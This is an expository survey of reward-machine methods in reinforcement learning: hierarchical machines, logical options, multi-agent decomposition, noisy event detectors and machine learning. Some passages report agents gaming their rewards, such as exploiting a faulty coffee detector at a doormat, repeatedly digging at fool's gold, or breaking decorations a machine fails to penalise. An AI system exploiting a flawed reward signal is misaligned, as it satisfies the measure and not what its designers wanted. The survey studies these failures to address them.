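Every extension has to choose a finite set of copies of each real step, small enough for the agent to process. The set must contain only transitions that the environment could have produced, and some of them must teach the agent something it needs. Keeping the set small is easy with small automata, even for several objectives or infinite runs, but not with counters, clocks and stacks, where the obvious ways to shorten the list can break the other two requirements. Keeping only copies with high rewards makes them look useful but can bias the estimates. Keeping only copies whose memory is close to the real one avoids that bias but may leave out the distant stage of the task where the same step would have earned a reward.

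A random sample, drawn before the agent sees the outcome, would be finite and unbiased. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested sampling for LPOPL in case its list of formulas grew too long, and the same could be done with counter values or whole stacks. However, with over a million possible stacks, a sample of 15 would be of little use because it would almost never include one that the agent was about to meet. Sampling from stacks that the agent has recently seen would be more promising, since these are finite and known to occur. The copies would still be valid only if the environment responded to the step in the same way with each stack.

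## Nested machines, shared subtasks and teams of agents

A pushdown reward machine uses its stack to store data, such as a route through a maze. Computer programs also use a stack to record where to continue when a subroutine finishes. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let reward machines call one another like subroutines, so a designer can draw a machine for making paper once and call it from every task that needs paper. The agent can also reuse what it has learned about making paper. Tabular HRM can't reuse learning this way because it trains a separate option for each arrow.

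### One call and its return

In their crafting grid, making a book takes paper and leather, in either order, and then one more event. Paper and leather each have a small machine of their own, which waits for two events in a fixed order. The book's machine calls both. It has five nodes: start, has paper, has leather, has both, and done. A successful run looks like this:

| Event | Active machine and node afterwards | Stack afterwards |
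|---|---|---|
| none yet | book: start | empty |
| first paper event | paper: halfway | return to book at "has paper" |
| second paper event | book: has paper | empty |
| first leather event | leather: halfway | return to book at "has both" |
| second leather event | book: has both | empty |
| final event | book: done | empty |

A call begins only when an event moves the called machine out of its first node. Until then, the book's machine stays at "start", and the agent can still pursue either ingredient. The paper arrow also requires that the first leather event not occur in the same step, so that one step cannot start both calls. No machine may call itself, directly or through others, so the stack has a maximum height, unlike the stack in a pushdown machine.

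The agent has one kind of option for reaching a single event and another for completing a whole call. At the start of the book task, the book policy might choose "make paper". The paper policy then chooses "reach the first paper event", and the policy for that event chooses the agent's moves. When the second paper event occurs, the option for that event and the paper option both end, and the book policy chooses again.

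If the agent sets out to get paper but triggers the first leather event on the way, the leather call starts. The agent drops the paper option, continues with leather, and can later update the value of choosing leather as if it had planned that choice.

Each event has its own Q-network, and so does each machine that calls others. Both kinds of network transfer to new tasks as long as the events, their detectors and the dead ends stay the same. For example, an option trained to avoid lava would take needless detours in a task where lava is harmless.

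The drawback is that this approach achieves only recursive optimality, the weaker of Dietterich's two standards. An event option receives a reward of 1 for its event and nothing for what follows, so it favours the nearest target, as HRM's coffee option does. The higher levels learn only from options that reached their goals, which keeps their estimates stable while the lower levels are still unreliable but also makes them plan as if the lower levels always succeed.

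### What nesting saves

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, which can be exponentially larger. In their example, each machine has three nodes and calls the machine below it twice. With h levels, the hierarchy has 3h nodes and the flat machine has 2ʰ + 1. At ten levels, the hierarchy has 30 nodes and the flat machine has 1,025, so CRM would have to make about a thousand updates per step on the flat machine.

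The hierarchy saves nodes by reusing machines. If each machine called the one below it only once, the flat machine would have two nodes at any height, while the hierarchy would keep growing with height.

Nesting also doesn't reduce the number of situations the agent can be in. Each node of the flat machine in this example corresponds to one node of the hierarchy plus the contents of the stack. An agent whose policy took the whole stack as input would still have 1,025 cases to learn. The nested agent learns faster because its policy for making paper doesn't depend on what the paper will be used for.

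The main test of learning speed used five runs, each on ten random maps of a 13 × 13 grid with four rooms and lava between the doorways. The researchers compared three methods: their options algorithm on a hand-designed hierarchy of machines, the same algorithm on the smallest equivalent flat machine, and CRM on that flat machine. All three learned the simplest task, filling a milk bucket, at about the same rate. On the two harder tasks, making a book with a quill and making a cake, learning with the hierarchy converged faster than either method on the flat machine. The paper shows this as learning curves and doesn't give the number of episodes saved.

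The advantage mostly disappeared in small grids, in grids without lava and in the water world, where an agent can reach the goal despite poor high-level choices or easily find rewards. In one of these settings the nested agent was slower, because it has a replay buffer for each machine and the higher-level buffers fill slowly.

Some of the difference in speed from CRM could also come from the two methods' exploration schedules. CRM's share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over 100 million steps, while each event option made the same change over 2 million of its own steps.

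### Learning the hierarchy from experience

The same researchers also had a program build the hierarchies, starting with the simplest tasks. It works as follows:

1. Collect event sequences from successful episodes and find a machine that accepts them.
2. Train the agent with that machine. If an episode contradicts it, for example by succeeding without reaching the "done" node, add the episode to the examples and find a new machine.
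3. If no machine of the current size fits all the examples, allow one more node.
4. When the agent does well enough on all the tasks at this level, move up a level, where arrows can call the machines already found.

Lower-level options help with the first step because they take the agent to useful places. In the four-room grid with lava, an agent using single moves needed 128.1 times as many episodes as one using these options to collect enough successful milk-bucket runs. The factor was 53.1 in a small grid with lava and 10.1 in a water world with balls to avoid.

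The program built the nested milk-bucket machine in 1.5 seconds on average. It took 3.2 seconds to find the flat version, and three other methods took between 17 and 348 seconds. For the book, the program found a nested machine in about three minutes, while no method found an informative flat one. But the search slows down as the library of machines grows. When the researchers allowed calls only to the machines each task needed, learning was 5 to 7 times faster in the crafting grid.

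This decomposition is only partly automatic, because people still supply the events, the list of tasks and the level of each task. The program then determines how the tasks fit together.

### Options that know nothing about the task

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates subtasks from the task more completely. It splits a linear temporal logic formula into things that must happen, such as fetching coffee, and things that must never happen, such as hitting an obstacle. It converts the first part into an automaton and the second into a set of penalties.

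Each subgoal gets one option, which trains on the environment and the penalties without any access to the automaton. After training, the agent knows what each option costs from each starting point and where it ends. A planner then combines these costs with the automaton. With no discounting and no outside events, the value of choosing option o in automaton state u at position s is

Q(u, s, o) = w(u) × R(s, o) + V(u′, s′)

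Here R(s, o) is the expected reward while the option runs, s′ is the state where it ends and u′ is the automaton state after its subgoal. V is the highest value among the options available next. The weight w(u) was 1 in all experiments.

Suppose each move costs 1 and the trained options take these numbers of moves:

| From | To coffee | To mail | To office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | not needed |
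| Coffee | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Mail | 8 | 0 | 4 |

For the task "coffee or mail, then the office", the route through coffee takes 13 steps and the route through mail takes 9, so the planner chooses mail. A greedy agent would choose coffee because it is closer. If the task changes to "coffee and mail in either order, then the office", the planner chooses coffee first, which takes 15 steps, over mail first, which takes 23. The planner finds both routes from the same table, without any further interaction with the environment.

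QRM can't reuse its estimates in this way, because they include the value of the later stages and become wrong if those change.

### When the plan is as good as any policy

Araki and colleagues prove that their plan earns as much on average as the best policy that chooses every move individually. The theorem relies on several conditions:

- Each subgoal is true in exactly one environment state.
- The best policy for each option always reaches its subgoal. Making every step cost something, and ending option training only at the subgoal, ensures this.
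- The best plan always finishes the task. Positive weights, a cost for every step and no other way to end the episode ensure this.
- The agent can finish from any automaton state using subgoals alone, whatever outside events occur.
- The agent knows from the start which outside events, such as a cancelled order, will apply.

The first condition rules out HRM's problem with two coffee stations. A designer would meet this condition by defining each station as a separate subgoal and letting the planner compare them.

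The planner checks the automaton only where an option ends, a difficulty the conditions leave out. If the shortest route to the mail crosses the coffee cell, the planner misses the coffee event. This does no harm when early coffee is useful or irrelevant, but it could make the agent fail a task that forbids coffee before mail. The framework can handle such a task by treating coffee as both a safety rule and a subgoal. However, the options must be retrained whenever a safety rule changes, because they learned their routes under the old penalties.

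The experiments used a delivery grid, a simulated two-jointed arm and a simulated robot arm that packs food into a lunchbox. Given trained options and a new task, the planner needed 10 to 50 passes to find a new plan, while a version that learned its plan by Q-learning needed about 50 to 250. The greedy agent needed no passes, but it chose worse routes when a task offered alternatives. Training the original policies took at least tens of thousands of steps.

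The framework also learned its first tasks faster than QRM, by about a factor of ten in the robot tasks. QRM eventually overtook it on the two-jointed arm, where the arm could enter each subgoal's small region at any speed. QRM learned to swing through one target toward the next, while each option accounted only for its own target. On the lunchbox tasks, QRM had not found a solution after 10 million steps.

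Araki and colleagues attribute this speed advantage to the reward that each option gets for reaching its subgoal, whereas QRM was rewarded only for finishing. Little of the advantage comes from the logic. The options for the two robots were also trained with a penalty for distance from the target. The researchers argued that reward machines couldn't use such a penalty because an automaton state doesn't specify its next target in advance, but numeric reward machines have since used distances in this way. The robot results also come from one training run per task for each method.

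### One policy for tasks it has never seen

The planner can handle a new task only if it already has an option for every subgoal. LTL2Action, the system by Vaezipoor and colleagues that solved the earlier puzzle of two rooms with locking doors, instead uses a single policy that takes the remaining formula as input. Its network receives the formula as a graph of operators and events, so it can process combinations that never appeared in training. LPOPL needs a separate Q-function for every remaining formula, so it has none for a new formula.

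Vaezipoor and colleagues trained their agent on random formulas from sets of up to about 10³⁹ tasks. At that size, nearly every test formula is new to the agent. They also trained the part that reads formulas in a very simple environment and then moved it to harder ones, where the agent needed less experience as a result. The task language stays the same while the environment changes, which is the reverse of transfer in the Logical Options Framework.

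LTL2Action gives up the options theorem's guarantee that the new plan is optimal when the theorem's conditions hold. The theorem doesn't cover the locked rooms, where "blue" is true in two places. How LTL2Action's network responds to an unfamiliar formula depends on how well it generalises, and people can't check its route against a table of costs. The network must also be trained on a wide range of tasks first, while the options need only one round of training per subgoal. For a warehouse with twenty fixed locations and stable safety rules, options and a planner look like the better choice. A formula-conditioned policy makes more sense when the best way to reach one subgoal depends heavily on the next.

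Besides DeepLTL, other later systems change how the policy receives the remaining task. The 2026 work on semantically labelled automata gives the policy features of the current automaton state, and ARM-FM gives it descriptions in ordinary language.

### Dividing one machine among several agents

A team of agents raises a different problem of reuse, which is whether agents that learned separately can work together. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts with one machine for the team's task and derives a smaller machine for each agent.

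Their main example has three agents and three buttons. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 cross a yellow area to the green button. Pressing the green button lets agent 3 cross a green area. Agents 2 and 3 must then stand on the red button together, which lets agent 1 cross a red area to the goal.

The designer lists the events that each agent can observe. To build an agent's machine, a program removes every arrow whose event the agent can't observe and merges the two nodes it connected. If one event could then lead from a merged node to two different places, the program merges those as well. The results are:

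| Agent | Events it observes | Its own task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow, red, goal | press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal |
| 2 | yellow, green, red, and stepping on or off the red button | wait for yellow, press green, stand on red |
| 3 | green, red, and stepping on or off the red button | wait for green, stand on red |

The team's machine has eight nodes and agent 1's has four, because everything between yellow and red becomes a single period of waiting.

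Each agent trains alone with QRM. When it does its part of a shared event, such as standing on the red button, a random signal with a 30% chance of occurring at each step stands in for its teammates. This assumes the teammates will always do their part eventually. When the trained agents work together, they must confirm each shared event with the others involved before moving to the next node.

### When the parts add up to the team's task

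Completing the smaller tasks doesn't always complete the team's task. Suppose agent 1 must open a door before agent 2 collects a package, but agent 2 can't observe the door opening. Agent 2's machine then requires only collecting the package, so the two machines together accept the two events in either order.

Neary and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the team finishes its task if and only if every agent finishes its own. First, the agents' machines, run side by side, must allow the same sequences of events as the team's machine and finish on the same sequences. Second, each agent must be able to detect its part of every event from its own position and node. Third, the agents must synchronise on shared events. A program can check the first condition. If that condition fails, the designer can let an agent observe more events, such as those involving the door, and check again.

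The theorem also limits how far the team's success rate can differ from those of its members. If agent i completes its part with probability Vᵢ when the team acts together, the team's probability V satisfies

max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N)

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.95, the team succeeds between 85% and 95% of the time. With ten such agents, the lower limit falls to 50%. These probabilities have to come from the team acting together, so success rates from solo training with simulated teammates can't simply replace them.

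The researchers tested the method in 10 × 10 grids, with ten runs per task. On a two-agent task, where the agents meet and then go to separate goals, it learned more than ten times faster than QRM controlling both agents as one. A hierarchical method in which the agents learned at the same time did slightly better. With ten agents, the separately trained agents learned the task quickly, but the hierarchical method and independent Q-learners failed to learn it in the time allowed. On the buttons task, the separately trained agents finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical learners.

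Central control was infeasible for the larger teams because a table for three agents would need about two billion entries. Agent 1's own table has at most 2,000 (100 cells × 5 actions × 4 nodes).

Each agent's policy carries over from solo training to teamwork only if teammates affect one another solely through the shared events. Two robots that block each other in a corridor would violate this condition, because neither met such an obstacle in training. The buttons task doesn't quite fit the model, which assumes that the result of an agent's move depends only on its own position and action. Agent 2 can enter the yellow area only after someone presses yellow, so the result of its move also depends on the machine state. QRM's counterfactual updates could then use a blocked move to teach the agent, wrongly, that the area is still closed in later machine states. The agents learned the task anyway,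 but the convergence proof for QRM doesn't cover this case.

*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) relaxes the test for a valid division. It adds a causal diagram of how events in the environment constrain later ones, and requires the team's machine and the agents' machines to match only after each is combined with the diagram. In the door example, the diagram could include the rule that nobody can collect the package while the door is shut. The wrong order is then impossible, so the division passes even though agent 2 can't observe the door event, and the agents have one fewer event to communicate. But if the rule is false because the building has another way in, agent 2 can collect the package too early, and both agents can finish their own tasks while the team fails.

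## When the event detectors or the machine are wrong

A single agent can also fail at its task even though its reward machine marks the task as complete. This happens if the labelling function returns the wrong events, or if the reward machine rewards behaviour that nobody wanted.

### A false signal in the coffee task

Suppose an agent without coffee walks past a brown vase and its detector outputs "coffee". The machine moves from u₀ to u₁, and the agent heads for the office with nothing to deliver. When it arrives, it gets a reward of 1 if the machine computes the reward from the detector's output, but 0 if a person judges the delivery.

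CRM spreads a false label to machine states that the agent hasn't reached, because it applies the same set of events to every machine state. In the coffee-and-mail task, a false "coffee" moves the copy for u₀ to u₁ and the copy for u₂ to u₃, so one misreading produces two wrong targets. A false "office" does more damage because, with α = 0.5 and all estimates at 0, it raises the estimate for that move in u₃ to 0.5, even if the agent is far from the office and has never carried anything. CRM copies correct labels just as widely, so it doesn't increase the proportion of false ones.

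Some of these errors matter much more than others. If the detector falsely reports "office" on 1% of steps, wherever the agent is, the agent's moves don't affect how often the error occurs, so the shortest route to the office is still the best policy for an agent with coffee.

An error tied to a place is different because the agent can go there and trigger it. Suppose the detector always reports "coffee" at (4, 5), a cell with a brown doormat that lies between the starting cell and the office in the earlier layout. The machine now registers the task as complete after two steps down. That route has a value of 0.9 from the start, while the real coffee run takes four steps and has a value of 0.729. If the reward comes from the machine, CRM converges on the doormat route. CRM's convergence proof still holds, but it guarantees the best policy for the reward that the faulty detector produces.

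### Random errors after training

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) measured how random label errors affect trained agents. They trained ten QRM agents in each of two grid worlds, with correct labels and handcrafted machines. During testing, they corrupted a given share of the labels by removing one event or replacing it with a random one.

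| Labels corrupted | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find it. The agent failed there only by running out of time after 500 steps. In SymbolWorld, a symbol and sometimes an arrow indicate what the agent must fetch and from which room, and the agent failed only by fetching the wrong thing.

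SymbolWorld looks robust mainly because random errors seldom hit the one label that matters, which is the label the agent receives when it first reads its instruction. If that label is wrong, the machine takes the wrong branch, and later correct labels don't return it to the right one. An attacker who could choose when to corrupt a label would do far more harm than random errors do on average.

### Digging for fool's gold

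Agents that train with a faulty detector can also learn to exploit it. Li, Chen and colleagues showed this with a mining robot on a small grid in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), and developed the example further in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024). The robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, where the episode ends. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot knows where it is but can't tell the two minerals apart. It has only an estimated probability of gold for each cell, which is 0.6 for one pyrite cell and 0.3 for the other.

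The simplest way to use these estimates is *thresholding*, which treats an event as true if its probability is at least 0.5. When the robot digs at the 0.6 cell, the machine moves to "has gold", and the robot often goes straight to the depot with pyrite.

*Independent belief updating* keeps a probability b(u) for every machine state instead of picking one. After each step, it computes

b′(u) = Σ b(v) × P(σ), summed over all v and σ for which δᵤ(v, σ) = u

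where v is a possible previous machine state, σ is a possible set of events and P(σ) is the detector's probability for that set. This looks more careful, but it treats every reading as a separate chance of finding gold. If the robot keeps digging at the 0.3 cell, its belief that it has gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

| Digs in the same cell | Belief in "has gold" | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
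| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does, so later digs reveal nothing new. The trained robots still dug repeatedly in one cell, even though they trained on the true reward, which was zero for pyrite. A likely reason is that each Q-value was an average over machine states, weighted by the robot's belief in each state, so anything that raised the belief in "has gold" also raised the Q-value.

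The fix in the grid is to update the belief only the first time the robot digs in each cell. With this rule, the robot learned to dig in several different cells before going to the depot, which does improve its chances.

In the 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues varied the size of the detector's errors. Thresholding worked well until the detector's estimate for any cell crossed to the wrong side of 0.5, and then it failed. Independent updating did poorly overall, while updating once per cell was much more robust.

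### Tracking dependence over time

A robot with a camera can't keep a list of cells it has already examined, since it never sees exactly the same image twice. For such cases, Li and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the machine state directly from the whole history of observations and actions, a method they call temporal dependency modelling. The network can learn that ten similar readings of one object provide little more evidence than a single reading.

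They tested it in three larger environments, with eight runs per method:

- In Traffic Light, a car fetches a package and returns home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. The car's camera faces forwards, so the agent can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. Agents that used thresholding often reversed through on red.
- In Kitchen, a robot has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't check from the foyer. With independent updating, it often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the chores were done kept rising. After ten steps, the belief for each chore would be 0.98.
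- In Colour Matching, a robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour matches a written name, and no other, before entering a portal.

Temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as an agent with the correct labels and reached similar final performance. Thresholding and independent updating each did well in some environments and badly in others. PPO with a recurrent network, which has memory but no access to the reward machine, made little progress in any of the three environments.

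Independent updating has a deeper flaw that a better detector can't always fix. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its cup is full, then looks inside and finds it empty. The belief in u₁ should fall to 0, but the coffee task's reward machine has no transition from u₁ back to u₀, so the update can't lower it. Li and colleagues use a two-state example to prove that when the agent can't see everything relevant, both thresholding and independent updating can produce the wrong belief, even with an ideal detector. Temporal dependency modelling can in principle represent the correct belief.

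Someone has to supply the correct machine states to train the network. Li and colleagues used 2,000 labelled episodes in each environment. The network also works for only one machine, whereas a coffee detector is useful in any task that involves coffee. General-purpose models may make the simpler detectors easy to obtain. In Traffic Light, GPT-4o received images and written descriptions of the events but no task-specific training, and it was nearly as useful a detector as a network trained on correct labels.

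### Learning the machine from noisy histories

Parac and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the agent has noisy detectors and isn't given a machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, learns the machine and the policy together. They assume that the agent always knows when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person is supervising.

The detectors' output goes through Bayes' rule first. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't, and 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. When it fires, the probability of coffee is

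(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Coffee is so rare that even with a very accurate sensor, a third of the coffee signals are false. An agent that starts in u₀ and gets one such signal has a belief of about 0.35 in u₀ and 0.65 in u₁. Prob-IRM updates this belief with the independent rule and gives it to the policy along with the environment state. The reward, also based on the belief, is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure.

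To learn the machine, Prob-IRM repeats the following steps:

1. Run episodes and store the event probabilities for every step, along with the known outcome.
2. Turn each stored history into ten definite ones by drawing every event at random with its own probability.
3. Give each distinct history a penalty that grows with the number of times it was drawn. Balance the penalties so that successes, failures and unfinished episodes all count.
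4. Use ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, to find the machine with the lowest total of size plus penalties for the histories it gets wrong.
5. Train the policy with this machine. If the belief at the end of episodes disagrees too much with the known outcomes, learn a new machine and restart the policy.

Step 4 lets Prob-IRM tolerate noise. It can leave a rare history unexplained if the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for adding arrows, whereas a method that had to fit every history would add nodes and arrows to explain each false signal. Prob-IRM also generates examples from its previous machine, because a well-trained agent keeps taking the same route and stops producing evidence about the others.

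### Shaping with a belief

Prob-IRM extends reward shaping to beliefs by averaging the nodes' potentials, weighted by the belief in each node. A node's potential is the number of nodes in the machine minus the number of arrows on its shortest path to success. In the four-node coffee machine, success has a potential of 4. Both u₀ and u₁ have a potential of 3 because each has an arrow straight to success, which from u₀ is for a cell with both coffee and an office. If the belief moves from certainty in u₀ to an even split between u₁ and success, with γ = 0.9, the added reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

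Shaping sped up learning on the coffee task. The formula gives success a potential of 4 and failure a large negative potential, but the added rewards cancel only if both are 0. As defined, shaping therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and it could make an agent too cautious in a task where success requires some risk.

### How well Prob-IRM works

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with three other methods, all trained with PPO. One had a correct handcrafted machine and tracked a belief over its nodes. Another was a recurrent network without a machine. The third, ISA, learns a machine as Prob-IRM does, but assumes that the labels are correct. They tested sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the task's first event was noisy, except that when either coffee or mail could come first, both of those sensors were noisy.

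| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent PPO | ISA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | matched the handcrafted machine | never reliable | much worse |
| Coffee and mail, then office | matched it | failed | much worse |
| A, B, C, D in order | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | failed | failed |
| Red, green, blue balls in order | close to it | learned slowly | much worse |
| Red before green, blue at any time | matched it | learned slowly | worse |
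| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | solved at every level | no progress | failed, even without noise |

The noise was milder than a confidence of 0.8 might suggest. That figure appears to be the probability that an event has occurred when its sensor fires, since these signals passed a detection threshold of 0.7 in a separate test and none passed a threshold of 0.9. Two of the 108 cells contain coffee, so by Bayes' rule, a coffee sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time would give that probability. Such a sensor would produce about two false coffee signals in 500 steps, the longest episode allowed on the coffee task. These noise levels therefore can't be compared with those of Nodari and Cerutti, who corrupted up to half of all labels.

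The method began to fail on harder tests. With a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, got worse at four and mostly failed at five, because error-free records of success became too rare. Learning the machine also took longer. On the A-to-D task at 0.8, it took 27% of the total running time on average and 75% in the worst case, compared with under 1% on the coffee task. When trained classifiers replaced the simulated sensors, neither Prob-IRM nor the handcrafted machine reached the best performance, although Prob-IRM was only slightly behind.

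When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, the machine learned by Prob-IRM did better than the correct machine, because the correct machine has a direct arrow from u₀ to success. At every step, the sensors give a small probability that both coffee and the office are present, so some belief moves along that arrow to the success node. The episode ends once the belief in the terminal nodes reaches 0.5, even if the agent has done nothing. This belief built up more slowly in the learned machine. A machine that is correct for perfect detectors can therefore be a poor choice for noisy ones.

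Prob-IRM also inherits the fool's gold problem. Parac and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays on the coffee cell by walking into a wall. Its belief in u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although nothing has changed. They report that this had little effect in their experiments. The size of the error depends on the sensor. If the sensor always makes the same mistake in the same cell, the belief should stay at 0.65. If each reading errs independently, a second signal is new evidence and Bayes' rule would give 0.995, so 0.88 is too low.

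### What PPO means for counterfactual experience

Prob-IRM's success doesn't show that counterfactual experience works with noisy detectors. An earlier version, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), used a tabular form of QRM, which required rounding the beliefs to a limited set of values. The 2026 version uses PPO because a neural network can take any belief as input and handle continuous environments. But PPO is on-policy, so the agent no longer learns from counterfactual experience.

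An off-policy learner could still make |U| copies per step, as in CRM. For each machine state ū, it would assume the agent was certain of being in ū and compute the next belief from the same event probabilities. However, an agent with noisy sensors is seldom certain, so the network would have to generalise from these copies to mixed beliefs. A misreading would also affect all the copies at once. Parac and colleagues did not test such a method.

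### Machines that read the observation directly

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* removes the separate labelling function. Each arrow in a symbolic reward machine instead carries a condition on the raw observation. For example, an arrow that would otherwise depend on a detector reporting "office" might require x and y both to be at least 5 and below 6. The designer therefore doesn't have to modify the environment to output events.

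Counterfactual updates work as before because the agent can check every machine state's conditions after each step. The resulting algorithm, QSRM, has the same convergence guarantee as QRM and performed identically in tests when both used the same random seeds.

A second algorithm, LSRM, learns the machine from observations and rewards. One version also learns the numbers in the machine's conditions. In a continuous version of the office, it learned a region that began at about 4.99995 instead of 5. This was close enough for a good policy, but the machine would occasionally give the wrong reward near the edge.

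These machines still need accurate observations. If the robot's position estimate is off by one cell, the condition fails just as a detector would. The experiments did not include noisy observations, and LSRM may be especially sensitive to noise because it requires each new machine to reproduce the rewards in every stored counterexample exactly. Conditions on coordinates are also much easier to write than conditions on images. No simple range of pixel values corresponds to "coffee", so a robot with a camera would still need some kind of detector.

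### Machines that demand too much

Even with perfect detectors, a machine can rule out the best route by imposing an unnecessary order. In the earlier building with one coffee station, fetching coffee, then mail, then going to the office takes 15 steps, while fetching the mail first takes 23. If the machine allows only "mail, then coffee, then office", the agent has to take the longer route. With γ = 0.9, that route is worth 0.10 at the start instead of 0.23. CRM can't correct this, because the longer route is the best policy for that machine.

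Li and colleagues note that policy sketches avoid the labelling function by learning when each subtask should stop, but handle only simple sequential tasks. A sketch always fixes the order of its subtasks, whereas a reward machine can allow either order, as the coffee-and-mail machine does.

Allowing any order makes the machine larger. Ten items in any order need 1,024 nodes, as with the ten boxes in the earlier example, while a fixed order needs only 11. A designer who knows that one order is always best can reasonably require it. Requiring one order is riskier when the agent will work in several buildings, because the best order may differ between them.

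Learned machines can also be too narrow. Parac and colleagues describe a task in which reaching either A or B counts as success. Adding an arrow for B carries a penalty of 6 points and leaving the B episodes unexplained carries a penalty of 5, so Prob-IRM keeps a machine that accepts only A. As more B episodes arrive, it can switch to a machine that accepts only B, and later switch back. They show that the switching could continue forever, but consider this unlikely in practice because each switch eventually needs exponentially more episodes.

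### Machines that leave something out

A machine can also omit a step that the task requires. Suppose a locked door keeps the agent out of the office until it has coffee. Every successful history contains both events, but a smaller machine that requires only "office" also fits them all. Parac and colleagues point out that Prob-IRM would learn this smaller machine. It gives the right rewards while the lock is in place, but if someone removes the lock, it will also reward an agent that arrives without coffee.

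Handcrafted machines more often leave out side effects. If the coffee machine has no arrows for broken decorations, breaking one doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the route through the decorations takes 6 steps and the route around them takes 8. The shorter route has a discounted return of 0.59 and the longer one 0.48, so the agent learns to break the decorations. Counterfactual experience doesn't help, because its rewards all come from the same incomplete machine.

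Once someone notices the damage, the designer can repair the machine fairly simply by adding a detector for broken decorations and an arrow from each working node to a bad terminal node. Anticipating the side effect is harder, and Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not solve this problem in general.

The agent also cannot find such mistakes by checking its rewards when the handcrafted machine defines those rewards. An agent that breaks every decoration on its way to the office still gets the reward that the machine predicts. Prob-IRM detects a bad machine when the machine contradicts an outcome the agent already knows, and LSRM detects one when the machine predicts the wrong reward. Both checks therefore need outcomes or rewards that come from outside the machine.

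## What people can read in a machine, and who writes it

The agent can't detect a mistake in the machine that defines its reward, but a person who reads a diagram of the machine might. This works only if the diagram shows what the person needs to know and the person understands it. The machine's author isn't always a person, since programs can infer machines from experience and language models can write them.

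### Subgoals, targets and reasons

The reward machine for the coffee task shows that the agent must get coffee and then reach the office, without breaking a decoration. During the task, the machine's current state shows the agent's progress. In u₀, for example, the agent still needs coffee. But neither the reward machine nor its current state explains why the agent moved left instead of up. The agent makes that choice using its Q-values, and the machine only supplies the rewards the agent learned them from.

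The machine state doesn't show where a CRM agent is heading either. In the building with two coffee stations, a CRM agent in u₀ walks to the far station instead of the near one because this makes the whole trip shorter. Someone who expected it to go to the nearest station might think it was lost. In the coffee-and-mail task, u₀ has an arrow for each item, but the agent never commits to one of them. It takes the move with the highest value, which may bring it closer to both.

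An HRM agent does choose a target, so a program can display "fetching the mail" while the agent runs the option u₀ → u₂. But this label describes the bonus that trained the option, and the option may have learned something else. For example, the label of the self-loop option in u₃ suggests waiting, but the option learns to deliver the coffee and mail.

Explaining an agent's individual moves takes other tools. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two of them on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. They used a saliency map, which highlights what the agent is attending to, and a set of bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expects. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. A reward machine could supply the categories for such bars.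 For the simulated runner, the bars could show the reward expected for laps separately from the penalty expected for force.

### Inferring a machine from experience

If nobody has written a reward machine, a program can search for one that fits the agent's experience. Suppose the agent enters the office in one episode and gets a reward of 0. In another episode, it reaches coffee, then the office, and gets 1. A machine with one working node can't fit both episodes, because "office" would have to give rewards of both 0 and 1 from the same node. The smallest machine that fits has two working nodes, and reaching coffee moves it from the first to the second.

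Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues took a different approach in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agents can't see everything relevant, so they need a memory. The program searches for a machine whose states help predict which events can come next. In CookieWorld, for example, an agent that has found one of the two rooms empty should expect the cookie in the other, so a state that records the empty room improves the prediction.

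*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) alternates between learning the machine and learning the policy. The agent trains with its current guess at the machine. When an episode contradicts the guess, the program adds that episode to a sample and infers a new machine. The agent keeps the Q-functions of any old machine states that have an equivalent in the new machine, so it doesn't have to start again after every correction. In many of the paper's tasks, this method quickly converged on optimal policies, while ordinary Q-learning and hierarchical methods still had not after a substantial number of steps.

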